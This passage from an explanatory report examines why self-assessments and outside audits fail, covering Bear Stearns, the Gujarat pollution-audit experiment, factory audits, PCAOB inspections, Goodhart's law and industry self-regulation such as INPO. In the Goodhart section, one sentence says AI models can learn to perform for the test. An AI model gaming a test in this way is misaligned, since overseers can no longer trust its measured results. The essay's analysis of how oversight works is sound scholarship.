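Section 404 is compulsory, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces it, also ran a scheme that companies could leave at any time. No American agency had legal authority over the parent companies of the five largest investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns). In 2004 the SEC offered them voluntary supervision. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains that they had good reason to accept, because it spared their European operations from supervision by the European Union.

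Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. That September the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published an audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). Kotz found that the SEC's supervisors had made no effort to get the bank to raise capital or reduce its debt, and had not pressed its managers to fix weaknesses in how they handled mortgage risk. They had also let the bank's internal auditors do work that Kotz thought outside auditors should have done. The SEC division that ran the scheme disputed the findings.

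Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the scheme on the day the audit came out. In an SEC statement, he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and blamed the scheme's failure on the banks' freedom to withdraw. By then the scheme had no banks left to supervise, because all five had failed, agreed to be sold or become ordinary bank holding companies.

Cox had a point, because a supervisor has little power to make demands of a bank that can leave. But he had repeatedly asked Congress for more authority, and his explanation drew attention away from his own staff. They did not need new legal powers to avoid some of the failures Kotz criticised, such as not questioning managers about known problems. Compulsory supervision also failed to stop the German banks from understating their risks.

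### Power's argument about the record of risk

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, thought the crisis revealed a deeper problem with how firms managed risk. He criticised enterprise risk management, which aims to manage all of a firm's risks in a single system rather than department by department. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argued that in practice this approach followed the "logic of the audit trail". Firms concentrated on producing records that someone could later check, and paid too little attention to risks that did not fit the records.

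Self-assessment was worst at capturing risks that arise from connections between firms. A bank can document that every department stayed within its limits and still fail because many other banks own the same securities and all try to sell them at once. No department is responsible for that danger, so it may not appear on any form.

Power also objected to how firms treated "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to accept. Boards tended to see it as a number to set and monitor. He thought it emerged from how people in the firm behaved and argued with one another, and that their values mattered as much as the metrics. If he is right, a board could approve a low limit and have a complete record of compliance while its traders kept taking risks the board would have rejected.

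The essay interprets the crisis but does not measure how common the problem was, and it only partly fits the German evidence. If banks charged more interest on loans they reported as safe, someone there had a fairly good idea of the risk, but the figures sent to the regulator did not reflect it. Power was more concerned with firms whose own records kept them from seeing a danger.

Power later gave staff more credit. In *Artefacts of risk management*, based on a 2016 essay, he describes people who work with risk registers and similar documents as "sometimes resisting and sometimes succumbing" to the pressure to make everything auditable.

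## Does an outside auditor solve the problem?

An outside auditor is the usual remedy when an organisation can't be trusted to judge itself, but outsiders can be careless, as the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case was when it let reports through unread. They may also depend on the organisation they examine for income. Researchers in India have tested how much that dependence matters and whether a different arrangement would make auditors more honest.

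### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when its High Court set up the scheme because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

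Under the scheme, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the results unreliable.

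Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, and lost.

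Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try another system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid whatever price it had agreed | A common pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
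| Back-checks | None that the auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

Late in the experiment, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the factories with ordinary audits, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit for soot and dust, but the back-checkers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checkers'. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

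Across all pollutants, ordinary audits falsely showed about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The reform cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more breaches at the factories with reformed audits, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

Factories with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings, though they think those readings were genuine.

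The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of those cases, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

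### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few factories to test them separately.

The best clue is the timing of the bonus for accuracy, which began a year after the other reforms. Just as it started, reported pollution at the factories with reformed audits jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks helped on their own. Audit firms reported more accurately at factories with ordinary audits if they had recently had a back-check at one.

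The parts probably also depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. If the factory still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency wins business despite the back-checks. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples, an honest auditor will lose money.

People sometimes cite the experiment in support of only one of its changes. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems written for AI policymakers, cites it as evidence that auditors are more accurate when paid from a common pool. That may be true, but the experiment did not test what happens when a government changes only who pays.

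The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They caution that the experiment lasted only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Auditors in clothing and toy factories

Western brands that buy from factories abroad often hire audit firms to check working conditions there. In 2012 hundreds of workers died in a fire at a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, where some could not escape because the emergency exits were locked and the windows had bars. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that prohibits such hazards. Managers could have unlocked the exits for the day of the audit, but the barred windows would have been harder to hide.

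One fire can't show how often such audits fail. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large audit firm between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, covering matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Several facts about the auditors and their clients affected the number:

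- **Payer.** Auditors reported 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did.
- **Familiarity.** They reported 0.3 fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.
- **Training.** A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Graduate degrees made no clear difference.
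- **Experience.** Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less.
- **Sex.** All-male teams reported the fewest violations, about 0.35 fewer than all-female teams and nearly 0.5 fewer than mixed ones.

Nobody repeated these audits, so we can't be sure that the teams that reported more violations were more accurate. But the researchers compared audits of the same factory, and the firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so well-trained teams probably didn't find more violations just because they went to worse factories.

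Who paid made a difference of only about 8 percent, surprisingly little given the results from Gujarat. One possible reason is that the buyers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid could not easily switch to a more lenient auditor, whereas a factory in Gujarat could. If this is the reason, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but the two studies measured such different things that this is only a guess.

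*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) concluded that organisations should not pay their own auditors and that auditors should rotate between clients. The case for rotation is less clear in company accounting. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a new lead auditor took over. This suggests that a fresh look helps, but the study found few other benefits. A new auditor also has to learn the business from scratch.

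### Enron, Wirecard and the inspectors of auditors

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. Raji and colleagues recount that many people believe Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

Auditors can also miss something as basic as whether a company has the cash it claims. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm that €1.9 billion the company claimed to have existed. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. Auditors need to get confirmation directly from the bank, because a company that invents a balance can also forge the documents supporting it.

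In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress let companies keep hiring their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC, to inspect those auditors. The PCAOB inspects firms that audit at least 100 public companies every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits at random but most because they look risky. They judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion, not whether the accounts were right.

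The PCAOB publishes its findings on individual audits, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In March 2026, it published some of these criticisms because a firm had not fixed the problems in time (PCAOB, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that PCAOB inspections work. Raji and colleagues cite one study which found that the inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market, and another which found that firms the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than firms it could not, most of which were foreign.

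The inspectors have often found serious faults. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditors lacked enough evidence:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
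| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the US stock market. Their combined rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2025. The rate for all their audits is probably lower, because inspectors mainly select risky ones.

### Did the audits improve, or did the inspectors soften?

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also sees the falling rates as real progress.

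In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate down to between 14 and 17 percent, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the latest drop. He suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms can contest a draft report, and the dates on the four reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date the year before.

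Kramer admits that this is speculation. The inspectors may also have chosen less risky audits than before. Kramer suspects special treatment for the largest and most influential firms, which the inspectors could have given while still finding plenty of faults elsewhere. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that they found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections confidential.

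The PCAOB has been under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of its board members. Canadian Accountant reports a budget cut of 9 percent and a staff cut of about 5 percent. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement cases over audits before its chair left in July and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

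The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it planned to close the office that represents investors, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

Not every change points to weaker oversight. In November the PCAOB set up five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It also approved a strategy running to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

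### What differs between audit systems

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care, transport and environmental protection:

| Question | How systems differ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Private firms audit children's toys, while public agencies inspect nursing homes | Car owners who can choose where to have their vehicles tested prefer lenient testers |
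| Who pays? | Often the organisation under audit, if the auditor is a private firm | Auditors do worse work for clients who may buy other services from them |
| Who sees the data? | All the systems give auditors some confidential access, which outside auditors of AI have struggled to get | PwC's factory auditors missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews |
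| Who checks the auditor? | An accreditation body, wherever organisations choose and pay their own auditors; for company accounts, also the PCAOB | Training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent |
| Who learns the result? | The public in some systems, only the client or regulator in others | Publishing food inspection results improved compliance in one study but did not work in others |

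Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a self-assessment if the organisation selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and faces few consequences afterwards. Accreditation and rotation are not enough to prevent this. The ordinary audits in Gujarat came close to it even though the auditors were certified and could not keep the same client indefinitely.

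### When is an outside audit better?

None of these studies directly compared outside audits with self-assessment. The Gujarat experiment compared two kinds of outside audit, so it does not show whether the factories would have reported their own pollution less honestly than the auditors did. Ordinary auditors there misreported 29 percent of readings, while English hospital trusts gave wrong answers about themselves in 24 percent of the answers checked. The checks were too different to tell from these figures which system is more accurate, but the figures give no reason to assume that an outsider will be.

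An outside audit is most likely to improve on self-assessment when the auditor can report bad news without losing work, and has the money and access to gather evidence independently. Someone should also repeat part of the audit without warning, and a bad result should have consequences. Gujarat's reform met all of these conditions for the worst polluters, and those were the factories that reduced their pollution.

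If the auditor relies on documents that the organisation has prepared, the audit mostly repeats the self-assessment, with an outsider filling in the form. It can also do harm, because buyers may trust an outsider's certificate more than the organisation's own word.

Gujarat's solution is also easier to apply to some audits than others. Any qualified team can measure a factory's wastewater in a day, so a regulator can assign a different team each year. An accountant may need much longer to learn a large company's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in such fields should stay with a client for more than a year.

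## What turns a working assessment into paperwork?

Some organisations gained from their misleading assessments, as the German banks did when they understated the risk of their loans. But dishonesty explains only part of the decay, because many people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case believed the aircraft was safe. Sociologists and economists have proposed other explanations, some decades before these failures.

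### Procedures adopted for appearance

In the 1970s, most theories of organisations assumed that a hospital or company has formal procedures because they help it coordinate its work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that procedures also make an organisation look competent to courts, funders and the public. Having a training programme, a safety department and a written policy makes it easier for the organisation to get money and survive, whether or not the procedures work. Meyer and Rowan noted that a large defence contractor may get paid for following the agreed procedures even if its product is ineffective.

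Such procedures often get in the way of the work. A general rule suits some patients or factories badly, and rules from different authorities can conflict. If managers enforced every rule and measured the results, they would mostly create a public record of their own failures. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore let their formal procedures and actual work drift apart, a practice known as decoupling. Goals become so vague that nobody can fail to meet them, as when hospitals, in their words, "treat, not cure, patients". Staff do the job as they think best, and managers avoid looking too closely.

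Boards, accreditation bodies and government agencies often go along with this, accepting an organisation's credentials at face value because trust is easier to maintain than constant inspection. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People who assume their colleagues are acting in good faith often work hard to keep things running, and inspections can lower morale by implying bad faith. Decoupling can even protect good work from a bad rule. It becomes dangerous when someone relies on the record to judge safety, as a patient choosing an English hospital did.

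It is often unclear whether managers intend the gap. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local managers responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged unintentionally. Mid Staffordshire's first declaration looks more like muddling through, since officers in three of its directorates had not known they were supposed to collect evidence.

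Meyer and Rowan's theory, which they presented without data, predicts that decoupling will be worst where results are hard to measure. A buyer can test a car, but it is hard to tell how well a school has educated a pupil, so a school depends more on looking like a proper school. Coglianese and Lazer recommended that, where results are hard to measure, regulators make firms plan their own controls. If both arguments are right, regulators tend to choose self-assessment in the fields where it is most likely to become empty. The theory fits the bank models less well because defaults are easy to count, and incentives explain that case better.

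### Work reshaped for the auditor

Meyer and Rowan described organisations that keep inspectors away from the real work, whereas *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), first published in 1997, is about organisations that change their work to suit inspectors. Michael Power, the accounting professor who later criticised banks' risk management, argued that political demands for accountability had spread auditing well beyond company accounts. Organisations responded by putting more of their work into a form auditors could check. Power thought people expected more from audits than auditors could deliver, and that audits often had harmful side effects because they imposed their own values on the organisation.

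Auditors cannot watch everything, so they often examine the organisation's system for checking itself. In the sausage factory, an auditor might ask whether there is a procedure for reading the cold-store thermometer and whether someone has signed the sheet, without measuring the temperature of the meat. This saves a lot of time, but it lets the factory improve its audit result by improving its documents. The assessors who judged Mid Staffordshire's cleanliness from about 24 documents had the same problem.

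Inspectors can have good reasons to prefer documents. They can check a training record quickly and in the same way at every hospital, and they can defend the finding if the hospital disputes it. A judgement that a ward seemed badly run is much harder to defend.

Power also had an explanation for why weak audits survive. In a 1994 essay, recounted in Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007), he argued that auditors and regulators both benefit from the gap between what the public expects of an audit and what it gets. Auditors can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators can appear to have things under control, so neither has much reason to correct the public's mistake.

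### Procedures that staff follow to no purpose

A procedure can also become empty when everyone follows it. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that researchers have concentrated on gaps between policy and practice, such as when a nurse ticks off a surgical checklist that the team skipped. Bromley and Powell think a gap between means and ends, where staff carry out the procedure but it does little for its purpose, has become more common and more damaging. The two assessors who passed Mid Staffordshire in 2007 did what the system required and still learned very little about the trust's wards.

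Observing surgical teams and sending them the results can help when they skip a useful check, as it did in Alberta, but when the check is useless, the same supervision makes them spend more time on it.

Bromley and Powell expect organisations to monitor more when nobody can tell whether a procedure achieves its purpose. They expect this to make organisations more complicated, keep them constantly reforming, and often divert resources from their main job. The regulation of English hospitals partly fits this description. It had major changes in 2005, 2010, 2013 and 2025, though the 2013 change also responded to a disaster. It is less clear that gaps between means and ends are now more common than gaps between policy and practice, since researchers who observed surgery kept finding large gaps between policy and practice.

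### When a measure becomes a target

Regulators can widen these gaps by attaching rewards or penalties to a result. Goodhart's law, named after the former Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart, states that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

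This can happen without any cheating. In the Dutch hospital, patients with a completed surgical checklist died less often, perhaps partly because teams skip the list in emergencies. If a health ministry responded by making every team complete the list, emergency patients would have completed lists too, and completion would predict survival much less well. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a useful measure can fail when people rely on it too heavily, a problem that also affects AI models that learn to perform for the test.

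Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is more pessimistic. It holds that the more a number matters to decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. When some American police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. The police statistics improved, but the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the best deals.

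Even elaborate safeguards can fail to make a number trustworthy. In Chicago in the 1970s, officials guarded the vote count with many precautions and the census with few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The German banks provide much better evidence, because they understated risk only where doing so saved them capital.

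### When effort follows the reward

A reward can also do harm when the measure itself stays accurate. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a mathematical study of workers who have several tasks, or one task with several aspects. They used the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The bonus makes an hour of test preparation more valuable to the teacher than an hour on anything the test leaves out, so a teacher with limited time may neglect what isn't tested.

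Suppose the sausage factory's safety manager has ten hours a week to split between keeping records, which head office can score, and walking around the factory looking for hazards, which it cannot measure. Each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before (here, results grow with the square root of the hours). The manager cares equally about both tasks, so she spends five hours on each. Then head office introduces a bonus that makes good records twice as valuable to her.

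| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on records | 5 | 8 |
| Hours looking for hazards | 5 | 2 |
| Quality of records | 100 | 126 |
| Hazards found | 100 | 63 |

The manager has not lied, and the records are better. Head office sees a 26 percent improvement but cannot tell that she now finds 37 percent fewer hazards.

The example depends on the two tasks competing for her time. If she could not complete the records without finding the hazards, the bonus would improve both. Michigan's intensive care units came closer to this arrangement because they received infection figures, which they could not lower by ticking boxes.

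When tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer may do better with a weak bonus or a fixed salary. Their model also suggests that dividing tasks between jobs can help. If a clerk kept the factory's records, a bonus for good records would no longer take the manager away from the factory floor. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), Holmström said his work had moved from a narrow focus on pay to a broader view, in which firms rely heavily on incentives other than money.

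### When a false declaration pays

The safety manager told the truth, but a hospital board that knows it has missed a standard may be tempted to lie. Admitting the fault has consequences such as a lower rating and bad publicity, while falsely declaring compliance risks a penalty only if the board is caught. The board is better off lying if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is less than the harm from admitting the fault.

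The annual health check was meant to send inspectors to about 20 percent of trusts, and in the visits that the BBC reported, they checked 4 of the 44 standards. If inspectors had chosen the trusts and standards at random, they would have had a 0.20 × 4/44, or about 1.8 percent, chance of checking any given false answer. Lying would then have left a trust worse off on average only if the penalty was more than 55 times what it would have lost by answering honestly.

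The inspectors did not choose entirely at random, however. They sent about half their visits to trusts with suspicious data, and usually checked the standards they doubted most. The odds therefore varied a great deal:

| Situation | Chance that inspectors check the false answer | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with unremarkable data, open only to random visits | about 1% | about 100 |
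| Average trust | 1.8% | 55 |
| Trust certain of a visit, with the standards chosen at random | 9% | 11 |
| Trust certain of a visit, with the false answer among the four most doubtful | 100% | 1 |

Targeting visits made lying much riskier for a trust that already looked bad, but somewhat safer for one whose data looked normal. Only the random visits could expose a trust whose problems did not show up in the regulator's statistics.

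These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false answer they check. If they missed half, the penalties would have to double. But a trust that lied repeatedly ran a greater risk. With ten false answers and random selection, the chance that at least one was checked would have been about 13 percent.

A trust lost rating points for a misdeclaration, but admitting a breach could also lower its rating, so the penalty for misdeclaring was probably far less than 55 times the penalty for honesty. If boards had cared only about the official penalties, nearly all of them would have claimed full compliance, but in the first year almost two thirds did not. Many boards must have been honest, or afraid of something else, such as personal disgrace. The calculation shows that the official penalties did little to keep boards honest, but it doesn't show how many boards lied.

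It also shows that how much people lose by admitting a fault matters as much as the penalty. If they lost half as much, a penalty half as large would be enough. Penalties for American companies may instead have made it riskier to admit weak controls.

### How honest people empty a checklist

A strong belief that something is safe can make an assessor discount every sign that it is not. Suppose engineers put the chance that an aircraft has a fatal flaw at 1 in 1,000, and then see a warning sign that is ten times as likely in a flawed aircraft as in a sound one. That raises the chance to only about 1 in 100, so they may reasonably conclude that the sign has an innocent cause. But after three such signs, each independent of the others, the chance is about even. A team that explains away each sign and then returns to its original estimate will never notice the danger. Something similar could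 have happened with the Nimrod, whose fuel leaks came to seem normal, though repeated leaks are not independent evidence.

An organisation that outsources an assessment can lose much of its benefit, because the consultants take what they learn about the hazards with them when they leave. This probably happened with the Nimrod's safety case. Consultants can still be worth the money to an organisation that mainly wants to look respectable. Meyer and Rowan observed that they can be very important for an organisation's legitimacy, even though they are often hard to justify by any gain in productivity.

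Assessments also tend to grow. After an accident, adding a question is easy and shows that managers have responded, while anyone who removes a question risks blame if something goes wrong. Someone with 20 minutes can spend a minute on each of 20 questions, but only 20 seconds on each of 60. Important questions get no more time than trivial ones unless somebody has marked them out. The evidence for this mechanism is mainly testimony, such as Haddon-Cave's complaint that long safety cases gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention.

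Finally, the people who know why a question is on the form may leave. Imagine that the sausage factory asks staff to check one door every evening because its seal once failed and let the meat warm up. Ten years later, nobody remembers the seal. Staff may tick the box whenever the door is closed, without checking the seal, or a new manager may delete the question as pointless. Some Canadian hospitals rewrote the surgical checklist in ways that could remove the conversation it was meant to start. Their staff may have forgotten the purpose of that conversation, or they may have known it and found the conversation inconvenient. This mechanism has less direct evidence than the others.

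### What would count against Power's thesis?

Power's thesis is hard to test because almost any outcome seems to fit it. Maltby objects that Power avoided defining an audit because he thought what auditors do matters less than how people use the idea. This lets him treat very different activities as one phenomenon, which Maltby mocks by adding a Scottish school project in which children audit their own snacks. When an audit misses a fraud, Power can say that the public's unmet expectations are useful to auditors, and when the public asks for better audits, he can call this a symptom of anxiety, so anyone who defends auditing looks gullible.

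Maltby also complains that Power left out the people who would benefit from better audits, such as employees and investors who might have cut their losses if auditors had warned them. Companies regularly resist the environmental and ethical audits that charities and trade unions demand, which they would have little reason to do if audits were only a comforting ritual. Even an audit that a company pays for can produce unwelcome news. In 1997, Ernst & Young's audit for Nike reported lethal dangers to workers in Vietnam.

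Power has accepted some of the criticism. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had identified in his original argument. The argument concentrated on Britain, it did not explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, and it tended to rely on cases where auditing had already had the effects he described. This last problem also affects research based on accident reports. Power responds with a newer model of how creating an audit trail shapes an organisation, and he suggests studying this process in detail inside organisations.

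A fair test of Power's thesis would use organisations chosen before anyone knew the results. A regulator could introduce a new audit at half of a country's hospitals, chosen at random, while researchers measured care independently at all of them. The thesis suggests that records would improve much more than care, and that staff would spend more time on documents. If care improved as much as the records, including in areas the auditors did not examine, that would be evidence against the thesis.

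The Gujarat experiment comes closest to such a test, although it compared two kinds of audit and had no unaudited group. The ordinary audits fit Power's description well, but the reformed ones led the worst polluters to cut their emissions. That result contradicts any version of the thesis in which what auditors do makes no difference.

Meyer and Rowan proposed studies that could prove their theory wrong. In one, researchers would ask banks how much they would lend to firms that differed only in whether their business plans came with econometric projections. If the projections made no difference, that would weaken the claim that organisations gain resources by adopting procedures for appearance.

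## What has kept self-assessment honest in other fields?

People are more likely to report a fault when admitting it does them little harm and somebody would probably find out if they hid it. Several industries and governments have tried to create these conditions. The US nuclear and chemical industries each began to regulate themselves after a disaster, but only the nuclear industry gave its oversight body much power over companies that performed badly.

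### INPO and Responsible Care

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund and oversee it themselves. But the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, published by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that they also gave it the authority to press individual members for change.

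About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people on loan from other companies. They watch the operators at work, and INPO grades the plant and briefs the company's chief executive. Other chief executives learn the grades too, so a bad one is embarrassing. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also listed insurance rates among the pressures on members. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Michael Wallace, a former nuclear executive, says this pressure can lead to new management or even a shutdown.

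Nuclear companies have good reason to worry about one another's plants, because US law requires all reactor owners to contribute to compensation after a severe accident at any reactor. Jack Devanney, a commentator who much prefers INPO to the NRC, argues that this made the companies each other's insurers and gave INPO its power over them. Even so, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and Wallace recounts that senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

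INPO also benefited from a regulator's backing. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant kept running until the NRC closed it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then complained to the company's board, and the two top executives left.

American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by 2010, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and its reports are confidential. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the companies' own teams.

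INPO also missed one of the most dangerous faults in the industry's history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years, but neither INPO's teams nor the NRC inspectors stationed at the plant had found it. The plant's owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about their inspections of the lid, and paid $28 million.

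Experienced visitors can miss a fault when they rely on a nuclear plant's own account of a part they have not examined. INPO and an industry group wrote *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which deals with attitudes to safety as well as equipment and procedures.

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members of the main American trade association had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations tend to impose such codes in industries the public distrusts. At first, companies mostly reported their own progress and faced no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

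*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Chemical companies in general were becoming cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002).

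Lenox's later paper, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), discusses three problems that such programmes face. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look responsible (adverse selection). A company may make less effort once it has joined (moral hazard), and companies outside can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). The comparison with non-members cannot show how much each problem mattered. Some members may also have improved slowly because they had already made the cheapest reductions.

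The association replaced its codes with a single management system in 2002, and later required members to have outside auditors certify it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with helping the programme improve. He also argues that successful programmes usually face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use outsiders to check compliance. Certification mainly shows that a company has suitable procedures, not that it pollutes less, so the change is only weak evidence that outside certification works.

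The nuclear programme had other advantages besides its penalties. INPO has only 27 members and deals with one kind of plant. For its first two decades, most members were regional monopolies that could share their mistakes without helping a competitor. The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill considered INPO as a model for oil companies. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation.

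### Do inspections make workplaces safer?

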